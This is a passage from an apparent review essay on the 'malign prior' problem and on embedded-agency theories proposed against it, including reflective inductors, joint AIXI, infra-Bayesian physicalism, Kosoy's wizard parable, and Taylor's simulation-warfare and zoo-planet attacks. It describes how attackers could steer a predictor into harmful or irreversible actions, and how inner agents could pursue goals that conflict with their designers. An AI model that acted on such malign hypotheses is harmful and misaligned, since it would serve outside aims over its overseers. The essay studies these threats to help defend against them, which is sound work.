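In the second step, the inductor draws a hypothesis at random, with shorter ones more likely, and keeps it with a probability equal to the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the data so far. If it rejects the hypothesis, it draws again. The chance that it ends up keeping a given hypothesis is therefore proportional to the hypothesis's prior weight times the probability it assigned to the data, as in any Bayesian prediction.

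Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this inductor's predictions converge to the true probabilities in every world a machine with the oracle could generate. Their example is almost exactly Wentworth's adversary, a world that produces whichever bit the inductor considers less likely. They add that one could do this to a real predictor. The reflective inductor learns to assign each bit a probability of one half, and this time the true world is among its hypotheses.

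Self-fulfilling forecasts, by contrast, can have more than one consistent answer. Suppose T outputs whichever bit the oracle reports as more likely. The two conditions then allow T to always output 1, always output 0, or choose evenly between them. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), describe the oracle's role as selecting one such fixed point that all the players know. Reflection guarantees that a consistent forecast exists, but in the bank example both "run" and "no run" are consistent, and an inductor that causes a run by predicting one is as accurate as an inductor that prevents a run by predicting none.

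### Whether the attackers lose anything

The reflective inductor repairs the failure that Wentworth identified, but it doesn't seem to weaken the attackers, so Christiano's claim seems correct. An ordinary program is a machine that never consults its oracle, so every malign hypothesis in the original argument is still available at nearly the same length. The intended hypothesis still needs its bridge rule, so the previous section's bit count still applies, give or take a constant for the change of language. The example of the ten unanswered questions also applies unchanged.

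The new inductor might be easier to attack. nostalgebraist had doubted that anyone inside a computable universe could work out what an uncomputable inductor would predict. But a reflective inductor's hypotheses include universes with access to the inductor's own oracle, and inhabitants who could use that oracle could calculate the inductor's predictions as precisely as they liked. Giving them that access would take some extra bits in the description of their physics, which would lower their universe's prior weight.

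Wentworth could object that this isn't the complete theory he was hoping for. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that the real world contains no reflective oracles and that real predictors will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts. But Wentworth argued that attackers matter only where reflection breaks the guarantee. Here the guarantee covers worlds that react to the predictor, yet attackers can still deviate on questions without feedback or wait to deviate until one decisive moment.

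### Joint AIXI

Another way to embed an agent is to make it predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study what happens when one does this to AIXI in the most direct way. Ordinary AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as given and predict only the percepts (observations and rewards) that follow. Wyeth and Hutter instead apply the universal distribution, written ξ, to the whole sequence of actions a and percepts e. They then derive an environment from it by multiplying the probabilities of the percepts alone:

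probability of e₁…eₜ given a₁…aₜ = ξ(e₁ | a₁) × ξ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) × … × ξ(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ).

Joint AIXI is the agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward in this environment. Its actions count as evidence, so a hypothesis gains weight by predicting them, even if it predicts the percepts no better than other hypotheses do.

People had generally assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail. Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as if an adversary chose them, because AIXI's decision procedure is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. In their test environment, each percept repeats the action before it. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's mixture gives the correct percepts a probability that falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI's mixture always gives them at least some fixed positive probability. The proof adapts a 2011 result of Lattimore, Hutter and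 Gavane, who constructed a sequence in which every even bit copies the bit before it, but the universal distribution never fully learns the pattern. They chose each odd bit based on the distribution's own predictions.

The failure depends on the fact that the universal distribution's probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one at every step makes joint AIXI's predictions converge to the correct percepts in any deterministic environment that keeps producing them, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, but the question is open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the sequences of actions that make its predictions fail.

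These theorems support Wentworth's premise that reflection can break a guarantee, since the damaging sequences come from someone who reads the predictor's probabilities. But the theorems concern whether an agent that models its own actions can learn its environment, and they don't involve malign hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter say that reflective AIXI "neatly resolves the problems in this paper", by which they mean problems of learning. They exclude infra-Bayesian physicalism because it departs too far from AIXI.

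Joint AIXI may also give attackers another weakness to exploit, although the paper doesn't discuss this. Suppose the agent has four possible actions, and a version of the intended hypothesis treats them as equally likely, so it loses two bits each time the agent acts. A malign hypothesis that predicted the actions exactly would gain 20 bits on it after ten actions, a factor of about a million, without predicting percepts any better. A version of the intended hypothesis that also modelled the agent well would cancel this advantage. The reflective class can include such a version, but it would need extra bits to describe the agent.

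### A stronger guarantee with the same gap

A reflective inductor doesn't have the weakness that Lattimore and colleagues found. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that it learns a computable rule covering only some of the bits, even if an adversary picks all the others. The proof compares the inductor with a hybrid hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the inductor's own probabilities elsewhere. The two have the same loss on every bit the rule doesn't cover, so any difference in their total loss comes from the bits it does cover. A machine with the oracle can compute the hybrid from the inductor's predictions, so the hybrid is one of the inductor's hypotheses, and the usual error bound limits the difference.

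Kusum's theorem also covers rules that only restrict the probability of a 1 to some range. Let d be the distance between the inductor's probability and the permitted range at a given step, K the length in bits of the shortest program for the range, and C a constant. Then

2 × (expected sum of d² over all steps) ≤ (K + C) × ln 2.

So the expected number of steps on which the inductor is off by more than ε is at most (K + C) × ln 2 / (2ε²). If K + C is 100 bits and ε is one half, the bound is about 139 steps, even in an infinite sequence that an adversary partly controls.

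Wentworth could hardly have asked for more than this from a theory of reflection, but it would let attackers mislead the predictor badly on 139 occasions, and they might need only one. Like the original bound, the theorem doesn't restrict when the errors occur. It also concerns only bits that the inductor later sees, since in Kusum's setting "each outcome is observed before the next prediction". Kusum also proves that the inductor is well calibrated, which means roughly that if it keeps giving probabilities between 70 and 80 per cent, the frequency of 1s on those occasions approaches that range. But a single false prediction has no lasting effect on that frequency.

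Logical induction, which Wentworth had wondered about, doesn't obviously do better. Kusum compares these results with those of Garrabrant and colleagues, who developed logical induction. One of the Garrabrant group's theorems gives predictions whose average error converges to zero, but only under a condition on feedback.

### Embedded universal predictive intelligence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops self-prediction into a general theory of agents. The agent's hypotheses are "universes", programs that generate its actions as well as its percepts. Such an agent can learn about others from its own behaviour. In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent, each can take its own inclination to cooperate as evidence that the other will too, and both cooperate.

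For this to work, the agent's hypotheses must include universes that contain agents like itself. Meulemans and colleagues achieve this with a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which is a mixture ρ over machines that can consult an oracle about ρ itself. When asked whether ρ gives a certain next bit a probability above p, the oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random. The definition is circular because ρ depends on the machines' behavior, which depends on the oracle's answers about ρ. The main technical result is that a consistent solution exists for every suitable prior, including one that weighs machines by their simplicity, though the solution may not be unique. In any universe from this class, the inductor's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

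A reflective oracle may arbitrarily assign the missing probability of machines that run forever to 0 or 1, while the new inductor leaves it out. The tradeoff is that all agents using the inductor must share one prior, and they can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, which limits how many steps ahead they can plan.

Like the work on joint AIXI, these theorems ensure that agents can predict themselves and each other without contradiction. They put no special limit on malign hypotheses. A negative result from Meulemans and colleagues does bear on Christiano's reply. They prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, there are beliefs under which each agent considers its own policy optimal and never meets evidence to the contrary. An agent with such beliefs, which they call dogmatic, might think that any departure from its present policy would be disastrous,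 so it never departs and never finds out whether this is true. These beliefs are chosen to fit the policies, and the result doesn't imply that a simplicity prior would favour them. Still, it confirms that an agent with an accurate model of itself can be permanently wrong about what it never observes.

Leike and colleagues had met the same difficulty with reflective agents. In an unfamiliar environment where one wrong action can do permanent damage, an agent that maximizes expected reward may avoid the actions that would correct its beliefs. They recommend Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes agents explore enough to learn to play well against each other, but it looks like a poor defence against attackers. If a malign hypothesis has 1024 times the weight of the intended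 one, the agent will almost always act on the malign one, and if the attackers recommend an irreversible action, taking it once may be enough for the attack to succeed.

The theory also does not remove the need for a bridge rule. As Meulemans and colleagues define it, a universe writes one agent's actions and percepts in order on a single tape, so a program that starts from the laws of physics must still find that agent and translate its actions and percepts into symbols.

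## The view that removing bridge rules removes the decisive advantage

Kosoy thinks attackers get their decisive advantage from the bridge rule, and theories of self-prediction leave that rule in place. Like Wentworth, she looks to a better theory of embedded agents for a remedy. But her argument is about how a hypothesis accounts for the predictor's position in the world, and it would hold even if nothing reacted to the predictions. She also expects less from the remedy than he did, since attackers would still appear among an embedded predictor's hypotheses, though without their enormous advantage over the intended one.

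### What the attack requires

Xu describes the universal prior as strange and its notion of simplicity as unintuitive, which suggests that a more ordinary reasoner might be safe. Kosoy disagrees. She thinks the attack needs a bias towards simple explanations, a Cartesian predictor, and enough reasoning power to work out which other universes might exist and what their inhabitants would want. She calls this kind of reasoning metacosmology. It doesn't take unlimited computing power, because broad statistics about other civilizations are enough.

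Kosoy then looks for an ingredient that a designer could remove. Some bias towards simplicity has to stay, because any powerful learner needs it. A designer could hope that the predictor never gets good enough at metacosmology, but that protection would disappear as the predictor improved. The remaining ingredient is the Cartesian predictor, and Kosoy concludes that any robust defence probably has to remove it.

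She illustrates the problem with a story. Seven wizards summon a being of vast intelligence, whom they call the Holy One, to save their world from monsters. The being soon understands that world's laws and could easily save it, but it can't explain why it is the Holy One and not a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. It is a Cartesian agent, so it wants a theory of its own observations, which depend on who it is as well as on the laws. It finds one in metacosmology, according to which many simple universes contain civilizations with a motive to simulate the Holy One's point of view and to write the simulation where a short rule would be enough to locate it. The being concludes that it lives in such a simulation and starts doing what the simulators want.

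The simulation hypothesis wins because it explains the being's vantage point, which is a long and arbitrary fact under the ordinary hypothesis. It explains hardly anything about the laws of the wizards' world. A milkmaid who reasoned the same way would find the simulation hypothesis less convincing, since attackers have little reason to target milkmaids.

One might doubt that any argument about other universes could deserve 95 per cent confidence. Kosoy replies that this doubt comes from not knowing any metacosmology, and asks us to imagine that metacosmology explained the exact values of physical constants that no other theory could explain. That would be impressive evidence, but in her story the simulation hypothesis explains only a vantage point. The story is convincing only if a predictor counts the information needed to specify its vantage point just as it counts the information needed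 to specify the laws of physics. Universal induction does this, because it penalizes a program for every bit, regardless of what the bit describes.

Kosoy gave a more ordinary example of the same bias in a 2022 interview with Filan on *14*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Someone throws a towel over a robot's camera, and every pixel goes black. A Cartesian hypothesis can specify that event in a few bits, and with a few more it can add that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes whenever the event happens. A physicist would dismiss this idea immediately, because nothing in physics singles out this camera and a physical law that mentioned it would have to be very long. A Cartesian predictor gives the idea serious weight because the event is simple to describe in terms of the predictor's own observations.

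In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth says that anyone who thinks like a security engineer should expect a predictor to be exploitable in some way if it doesn't expect to be running on a computer. But he has many reservations about whether this particular exploit works.

### The exact claim, and a challenge to Christiano

Kosoy and Appel accept that attacks on an agent without bridge rules are still possible, but claim that the malign hypotheses would be "not overwhelmingly likely compared to the true hypothesis". How much this matters depends on the size of the malign hypotheses' advantage. Kosoy gave Filan the example of a simulation hypothesis whose simpler reading rule saves a hundred bits, in which case the predictor would assign it practically all the probability.

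If a malign hypothesis has only a modest lead over the intended one, a confidence threshold might protect the predictor, because the intended hypothesis would have enough weight to block actions that conflict with it. With a lead of a hundred bits, the threshold would have to let extremely improbable hypotheses block actions, and the predictor would hardly ever act. Kosoy therefore considers embeddedness an incomplete defence, but one that makes the confidence threshold workable, which she thinks would be hopeless for a Cartesian predictor.

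She challenged Christiano to say what a malign hypothesis explains about the laws of physics that the true one doesn't. In the earlier count of bits, the malign hypothesis contained our physics plus another universe. If hypotheses don't need any bits to specify the predictor's vantage point, it's hard to see what the extra universe contributes.

She has also put the point as a dilemma. If our laws become much shorter when derived from a universe of attackers, then by the ordinary standards of simplicity we very probably live in a simulation. A misled predictor would then be a minor concern, since the simulators will probably switch us off once the attack is over. If our laws don't become much shorter, the malign hypotheses can't have a large lead.

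I find the second half of this argument convincing as far as physics goes, but it doesn't rule out an advantage from another source, such as the attackers' ability to guess which predictors matter most, which Christiano's answer relies on. The first half is less reassuring to a designer than it sounds, because even if the predictor's belief were correct, people in a simulation might still prefer a predictor that didn't work for the simulators.

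### How the theory locates the agent

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, each hypothesis covers both the physical world and what programs output. It can describe the physical world in any terms, such as particles, fields or the cells of a grid. The programs and their possible outputs are the same for every hypothesis.

An agent with limited computing power doesn't know what most programs output, so it considers many possible lists of outputs. The theory also assigns outputs to programs that never stop, which does no harm because no observation will ever reveal those outputs.

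The two parts of a hypothesis can depend on each other. If somebody runs a long calculation on a computer, the agent is unsure what the program will output or what number will appear on the screen, but it knows that these are the same number. Using this dependence, the theory defines a world as running a program if the world would look different had the program's output been different. The bridge transform works this out for every program at once.

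This requires what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where an agent can leave a program's output completely open without giving a probability to each possible answer. An agent that is certain 2 + 2 is 4 learns nothing by asking how the world would look if the answer were 5. Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilities the bridge transform fails, and implies more or less that every program is always running. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are therefore sets of distributions, and the agent judges a plan by the worst case in the set.

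The agent then looks for its own program, which takes a history of observations and actions and outputs the next action. A hypothesis predicts the histories on which its world runs this program. A program can obtain its own source code by a standard technique called quining, so nobody has to tell the agent what it is.

### A lever in a red room

In a small example of the calculation, a robot's program, G, receives a picture of a red room or a green room and outputs left or right. The robot then pushes a lever in that direction. Nobody has yet worked out which output G gives for each picture, so there are four possibilities. Under the hypothesis that the robot is in a red room, the lever moves in whichever direction G outputs for red.

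| G's response to red | G's response to green | Where the lever ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Left |
| Left | Right | Left |
| Right | Left | Right |
| Right | Right | Right |

Suppose the lever ends up on the left. The bridge transform finds the largest set of possibilities that are all compatible with this physical state, which here is the first two rows. Both rows give the same response to red but different responses to green, so the state of the world determines what G does on seeing red but not on seeing green. By the theory's definition, this world runs G on a picture of a red room, and nothing shows that it runs G on a green one. If the hypothesis is true, an agent whose source code is G should expect to see red.

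We can now add a 40 per cent chance that the robot's battery is flat, which leaves the lever in the middle. Whether G responds to red with left or right, the lever ends up on that side with probability 0.6 and in the middle with probability 0.4. The two distributions overlap only in the middle, by 0.4. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for a program with two outputs, this overlap is the highest probability that the world isn't running it. So the world runs G on red with a probability of at least 0.6.

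The same calculation applies to a malign hypothesis. Suppose attackers in another universe simulate the robot in its red room and record G's response in a row of cells. If G had responded differently, the cells would be different, so their universe also runs G on red. The malign hypothesis therefore also predicts that the agent will see red.

Neither hypothesis had to specify where to look. A Cartesian version of the robot's world would have needed a long rule for reading the camera, while the attackers could have kept their own rule short by writing in cells that are easy to describe. This trick achieves nothing in the physicalist version, because the calculation finds G wherever G runs, even if the place is hard to describe. The bits for both reading rules therefore drop out of the earlier count.

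The example may hide a difficulty, though, because it assumes that the lever depends on G. A hypothesis about the real world would start from the behaviour of particles and somehow have to connect it with the output of a program. Filan asked how much work this connection takes. Kosoy answered that the prior allows any connection, or none, and that evidence narrows down the possibilities.

But a prior that favours simplicity has to count the bits needed to specify connections too. If it took as many bits to specify that certain transistors compute G as to specify which pixels to read, the connection would amount to a bridge rule. A defender could reply that the connection follows mathematically from the laws of physics and the layout of the machine, so the hypothesis needn't specify it. That seems plausible to me, but nobody can check it yet, because Kosoy and Appel haven't defined a simplicity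 prior for their hypotheses. Kosoy suggests building one from machines that consult an oracle, whose answers would supply the Knightian uncertainty. Until somebody does this in detail, nobody can work out how much weight malign hypotheses would get.

### What the agent wants and which copies it answers for

To choose actions, the agent also needs a loss function, a measure of how bad an outcome is. If the loss is defined over physical states, for instance by counting paperclips, each hypothesis would need a translation from its own physics into the things the agent cares about. One hypothesis may describe the world in terms of quantum fields and another in terms of atoms, and neither description includes paperclips.

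Kosoy and Appel point out that this translation is itself a bridge rule, which attackers could exploit in the same way. They could encode a picture of our world, described in terms of what the agent values, in the simplest physical features of their own universe. Their hypothesis would then have a shorter translation than the true one.

The theory avoids this by making the loss depend only on which computations the world runs and what they output. A selfish agent wants the world to run the agent's source code on pleasant inputs. A paperclip maximizer wants the world to run a physics simulation containing many paperclips. It has no preference between paperclips inside and outside a simulation, because the theory doesn't distinguish them.

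This blocks one attack but may leave another open. If simulated paperclips are as good as any others, attackers who control a universe can offer to make them in exchange for the agent's cooperation, without deceiving it about where it is. The agent would value the offer only to the extent that it believed their universe existed, so the weight of the malign hypothesis still matters. But the attack would look more like a bargain than a deception, and Kosoy says physicalism becomes important for analysing bargains between agents in universes with no contact.

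In Kosoy's theory, the number of copies of the agent makes no difference. She asks whether two servers in separate rooms are two copies, whether they still are if they stand side by side, and whether one computer is two copies if it calculates every byte twice to catch errors. She sees no principled place to draw the line, so a world either runs the agent on a given history or it doesn't. Attackers therefore can't make their hypothesis more convincing by simulating the predictor a billion times. They also gain little by running it on every possible input. Such a world fits any evidence, but everything happens there whatever the agent decides, so the hypothesis usually has little effect on the decision.

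To compare policies, the agent works out what would follow if its source code behaved according to each one. If it assumes that the program follows the policy on every input, it must also account for the actions of any copy that someone runs on a made-up history. Such a copy would have false memories, so the agent could never be sure that its own memories were real and couldn't learn from them.

Kosoy and Appel restrict the assumption to continuous histories. In these, the world has run the program at every earlier step, and the program has actually chosen the actions that the history records. Any computer the agent has used must also have given correct results. Sleep doesn't break continuity, because the sequence of observations and actions resumes where it stopped. A simulation that starts partway through the history breaks it, and the agent treats that copy's behavior as part of its surroundings.

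This constrains attackers, who can't start a simulation at the critical moment with an invented past and expect the agent to choose as if it were the simulated copy. They have to run the copy through its whole history. That takes computing time, but it probably adds few bits to the hypothesis, since a universe that simulates the predictor from the beginning needn't be harder to describe than one that starts the simulation partway through.

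### What Kosoy and Appel have proved

Their theorems show that the bridge transform exists for every hypothesis they allow and leaves the original beliefs about physics and programs unchanged. They also show that applying the transform again to its own results adds no information, and that a finer description of the same world can reveal more running programs but can't make any of the known ones disappear.

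The theory also agrees with the Cartesian one when the Cartesian assumptions are true, as a replacement should. Suppose a selfish physicalist agent interacts with its environment through fixed inputs and outputs, and the other programs on its computer are independent of how it behaves. Then it gives every policy the same loss as its Cartesian counterpart would.

All of this assumes finite sets of programs and physical states and a fixed time horizon, and none of the theorems is about malign hypotheses. Kosoy told Filan that the work contained no bounds on how much the agent would lose while learning, though she expected simple ones to be provable. Her sketch assumes that the agent can learn which universe it is in by performing an experiment, and that it loses almost nothing by doing so. The agent should then do about as well as if it had known from the start.

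Such a bound would be of little use against attackers who imitate the true world until they deviate. An easy experiment done beforehand would not distinguish the malign hypothesis from the true one, because both predict the same result. The case for physicalism therefore depends on the prior weights, not on what the agent can learn. About a year after publication, Kosoy reported that she had made little progress on the theory's open problems and had found no new ones.

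### Would agents in the same universe agree?

Kosoy's second argument doesn't depend on counting bits. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two Bayesian agents have the same prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities are equal. Cartesian agents don't really have the same prior, even if both use universal induction, because each one's hypotheses are about its own stream of observations.

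She regards the malign prior as a case where agreement fails for this reason. An AI and its user live in the same world and see much the same evidence, but the AI concludes that it's in a simulation because simulators would have good reason to target it. The user has no reason to draw that conclusion. When people ask why a clever machine would believe the attackers' story when clever humans who have heard it don't, she likewise replies that the story is persuasive only from the position the attackers are targeting.

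She conjectures that an agreement theorem holds for physicalist agents in the same universe, since they don't privilege their own points of view. If it does, an AI could never come to believe a hypothesis that its user would be irrational to believe. She acknowledges that she hasn't proved this.

Even if the theorem is true, the AI and the user would both accept a malign hypothesis if it had more weight than the true one under their shared prior. The theorem would still rule out attacks that rely on a difference in viewpoint, which Kosoy considers the most serious.

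A proof would also have to deal with the case where attackers simulate the AI in full but produce only a convincing imitation of its user. Their universe would then run the AI's program on the right history, but not the user's program. The user could reject that hypothesis immediately, because the user's program is running. The AI couldn't, because anything it heard from the user might come from the imitation. Perhaps a suitable version of the conjecture excludes this case, for example because imitating a person well enough amounts to running the person. Otherwise the two could disagree even with identical priors and no bridge rules, because they would have different evidence.

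### The monotonicity problem

The theory has a strange consequence, which Kosoy considers the strongest objection to it. A physicalist agent can never prefer that a program not run. Suppose a selfish agent without a memory can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green one. Write L for its loss. Whatever its tastes, the theory requires

L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both) and L(neither) ≥ L(green only) ≥ L(both).

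The agent may prefer green to red, but it can't dislike red so much that it would rather see nothing. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. It makes death the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and creating another copy of the agent can never make things worse. For an agent that cares about the wider world, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about. Most people can imagine a life or a world that is worse than nothing, so the theory seems unable to represent their values.

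The lever example shows where the principle comes from. The lever's position showed that the world ran G on red, but nothing could show that it didn't run G on green. Some physical detail too fine for the hypothesis to include might have depended on the response to green, and the bridge transform always leaves this possibility open. Because the agent plans for the worst case, it would have to assume that any program it hated was running, whatever action it took.

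Kosoy and Appel's preferred response was that humans aren't perfect physicalists, since nothing in evolution required it. Another was that no agent can be certain what follows its first death, so an apparent preference for death might reflect a belief that something else comes afterwards. They also considered accepting the consequence. The easiest technical fix would be to assume that the world runs no more programs than it has to, but then the result about finer descriptions no longer holds, and they expected the assumption to damage the agent's ability to learn.

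They later noted that there seemed to be ways around the principle. In 2025, Ogren tried to do without it in a non-monotonic version of the theory.

The monotonicity principle doesn't directly affect the length of a malign hypothesis, so dropping it needn't weaken the argument about bridge rules. But the principle does limit what attackers can threaten. They can promise to run computations that a monotonic agent values, or threaten to stop running them, but they can't threaten it with extra computations, because no extra computation can increase its loss. If an agent regards some computations as worse than nothing, attackers can also threaten to run those. A version of the theory that fits human values better may therefore give attackers more to bargain with, and it would depend on malign hypotheses having low weight at least as much as the original does.

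### Cartesian agents that learn physicalism

Kosoy is unsure whether designers have to build physicalism in. A universal prior contains every computable way of making predictions, so a Cartesian predictor might arrive at physicalist reasoning without being designed to, and give it more weight as its predictions succeeded. That would make a separate theory less urgent and might explain how an ordinary learner could resist the attack.

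AIXI can't express a physicalist hypothesis. Such a hypothesis refers to the agent's own source code, and no finite program can contain AIXI's code because AIXI isn't computable. Computable agents have a milder version of the same problem. If a capable agent has a long source code, any Cartesian hypothesis that includes the code starts with little weight, and the agent needs a lot of data to learn it. A physicalist agent likewise needs its source code to express the Cartesian view, so it gives that view little weight.

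An agent with access to a separate computer might get around this. The computer could run a short version of the agent's program, and a hypothesis could refer to that version instead of spelling out the code. Kosoy gave Filan the toy example of an AIXI whose computer has a halting oracle. On that machine AIXI is a short program, so a physicalist hypothesis becomes short too. She thought this could relieve some of the problems, though an agent physicalist from the start would still have advantages.

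Kosoy has described another route, which she says she hasn't fully worked out. One of the Cartesian agent's hypotheses might itself be a physicalist agent, whose goal is to predict well and so gain weight within the Cartesian agent. It would have to use less computing power than its host, which would make it less accurate. Kosoy speculates that humans do physics in this way. We may keep an inefficient physicalist reasoner for questions that need one and use more direct models for everything else. That could help explain why science took so long to develop, and why people resisted the ideas that the Earth isn't at the centre of the universe and that humans evolved.

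An internal physicalist might see through the attackers' simulation, since it wouldn't need a special explanation for its vantage point. But it would also be an agent inside a hypothesis, predicting accurately to serve a goal that nobody chose for it, which is how the original problem arose. Kosoy says the change may be "out of the frying pan and into the fire".

The agreement conjecture wouldn't help here either. She expects two physicalists with the same goals to agree, but internal physicalists in two different Cartesian agents would have different goals, because each would be trying to gain weight inside its own host. She thinks this could produce serious conflicts with what the designers wanted, although she hasn't constructed a detailed example.

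## The view that embeddedness alone is not enough

Kosoy claims only that removing the bridge rule weakens attackers enough for a confidence threshold to hold them off. Christiano doubts it weakens them that much. Jessica Taylor, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, described an attack on predictors that do model themselves as part of the world. David Matolcsi later argued that the universal prior is not essential to the problem. If Taylor or Matolcsi is right, embedding the predictor may change how attackers operate without stopping them.

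### How close the intended hypothesis has to come

Christiano agreed with Kosoy that bridge rules give attackers an advantage, which they lose if the rules are removed. He hadn't mentioned this when he told Wentworth that a reflective oracle would leave the problem unchanged, because he thought Wentworth meant something else by embeddedness. But he still didn't think removing bridge rules would solve the problem, because attackers also get "big benefits from the influence update". He thought only a decision-theoretic approach had any chance of ruling them out.

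Kosoy answered that a confidence threshold could deal with those that remain. Christiano replied that such methods fail once malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999 per cent of the probability, which leaves one part in a billion for everything else. Ten halvings divide a number by 1,024, so thirty halvings divide it by slightly more than a billion:

2^(−30) ≈ 0.93 × 10^(−9).

If there is only one malign hypothesis, the intended hypothesis can therefore be at most about 30 bits longer than it. If there are a thousand malign hypotheses of that length with the same aim, the limit falls to about 20 bits.

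Christiano asks that the "benign hypothesis description is within 30 bits of the good hypothesis". This is a slip, because the benign hypothesis is the good one. The comparison only makes sense if "good" is replaced with "malign".

A threshold of 30 bits, or about one in a billion, lets any hypothesis with at least that much weight block an action. Since the weights add up to one, as many as a billion hypotheses could do so, and the system has to wait whenever one of them disagrees. Each further 10 bits multiplies that maximum by about a thousand, so 30 bits already seems generous, though it is not a sharp cutoff.

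In the earlier count of bits, this requirement limits the malign hypothesis's lead to 30 bits. Without a bridge rule, the lead is W − W′ − A − S, where W − W′ is the number of bits saved by the influence update and A + S is the number needed to specify the attackers' universe and its reading rule. A + S must therefore be at least W − W′ − 30. In the earlier case where the malign hypothesis led by 40 bits, the lead is 10 bits too large, so the intended hypothesis has too little weight by a factor of about a thousand. Raising A from 60 to 70 would meet the requirement.

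The answer is very different under Xu's guess that the influence update saves 30 to 40 bits. Any attackers' universe that took more than 10 bits to describe would then satisfy Christiano's requirement. Xu's lowest figure for A + S was 80 bits, which would put the intended hypothesis at least 40 bits ahead. Christiano didn't give a figure for the influence update in his exchange with Kosoy. His reply shows what embeddedness has to achieve for a threshold to work, but whether it falls short depends on that figure, which nobody has estimated well.

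### Whether the influence update survives the loss of bridge rules

In Kosoy's theory, the intended hypothesis needs no bits to specify which inductor is the predictor, so the influence update saves attackers bits that the intended hypothesis never needed. That leaves only the laws of physics for a malign hypothesis to explain, as Kosoy argued in her challenge to Christiano.

Christiano could reply that attackers can apply the influence update to whole worlds. Suppose that worlds where someone relies on an inductor for an important decision hold only one part in 2^40 of the prior weight. Attackers who ignore the other worlds need 40 fewer bits to pick out ours. The bits needed to specify our physics would then no longer cancel, and the malign hypothesis would outweigh the benign one if A + S were less than 40 bits.

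This reply runs into a difficulty, because a universe that takes fewer than 40 bits to describe has a prior weight of more than one part in 2^40. If anybody in that universe relied on an inductor for an important decision, the worlds worth attacking would hold more weight than we assumed, and the saving would shrink to less than A. The attackers can gain only if their own universe isn't worth attacking, perhaps because they already control it, or if our world matters far more to them than most of the others on their list. Both are possible, but the influence update looks much less powerful when used to explain our physics than when used only to pick out one machine among many.

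So Christiano's objection is strong against a predictor that no longer has a bridge rule but must still specify its own location. It is considerably weaker against the theory Kosoy was defending, unless connecting physics to the predictor's program takes many bits.

### Simulation warfare

Both sides of that exchange assume that attackers live in another universe, so the malign hypothesis has to describe an extra set of physical laws. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor imagines a case where the attackers can live in our universe. People give an inductor a sequence of bits from a sensor and ask it to predict the next bits, which someone in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year. The people will feed the actual bits to the inductor when the year is over, but they hope the prediction will give them the thinker's conclusions a year early.

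An ordinary universal inductor can't make the anthropic update that Christiano's attackers rely on. Taylor suggests that a naturalized version might. It would consider all the inductors in the world that have received the same bits it has, and predict what they will receive next.

Alien civilizations could then use some of their resources to guess which bits the sensor has produced so far. They would build their own naturalized inductors and feed them the guessed bits, followed by bits the aliens chose, such as a message that would manipulate anyone who read it. If the aliens guess well and build enough machines, most inductors with our inductor's history will be theirs. Our inductor predicts what inductors in its position usually receive next, so it will predict that the person in the room will say the aliens' message.

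Taylor calls this simulation warfare. The predictor uses the fact that it is an inductor, but the aliens have set things up so that this fact misleads it. A Cartesian predictor is vulnerable too, because a program that outputs its observations can also read them off an alien machine. Still, the attack shows that making the anthropic update is not a defence by itself.

The aliens don't have to predict the sensor's record, which for a camera is millions of bits that nobody could guess. Suppose they build many planets on which history unfolds just as it does on natural ones. Very few planets of either kind will produce our exact record. If the chance is the same for both kinds, it cancels, and the odds that our record comes from a built planet depend only on how many planets of each kind exist.

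The imitation has to be extremely good, though. If the aliens' planets fit the data worse than natural ones by even a thousandth of a bit per observation, a lead of 40 bits disappears after 40,000 observations. Crude simulations would probably lose their lead quickly.

A commenter on Taylor's post proposed a two-tier defence. The first tier ensures that the correct hypothesis has a probability comparable to those of the malicious ones, and the second deals with the remaining uncertainty. This is close to Kosoy's plan of combining embeddedness with a confidence threshold. For the first tier, the commenter suggested letting hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code with little added complexity, so that a short program could search through space and time for the place where that code runs.

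That would help against attackers in another universe, whose advantage was finding the predictor more easily, but it does little against simulation warfare. The aliens' machines run the same source code on the same record, so a search for the code finds them as easily as ours.

### Planets run as zoos

Taylor argues that instructing the inductor to ignore simulations would not stop the aliens. She grants that such an instruction could plausibly work against simulations. A simulated inductor runs on somebody else's computer and the light that reaches its sensor is calculated, so with a good theory of physical computation, it might be possible to distinguish it from a real one. But with so many galaxies available, the aliens can use real planets, similar to those on which life evolves naturally. She calls these planets zoos. On each one, nanobots influence what the person in the sealed room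 says.

On a zoo planet, the inductor is an ordinary machine, the sensor records real light, and a living person sits in the room. A test for simulation would detect nothing, because nothing on the planet is simulated. The inductor could not detect the difference from its data either, because the record up to the critical moment is the same as ours.

A designer could try testing for the planet's origin instead. But the aliens might let life evolve unaided and interfere only at the end, so the planet's origin would be natural too. The only difference left would be the interference, and to exclude it the designer would need a definition that covers nanobots in the room but not the many ordinary ways the outside world influences a person who is thinking. Taylor looked for the difference in a planet's influence on the rest of the universe, though she was pessimistic about weighting inductors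 by their importance.

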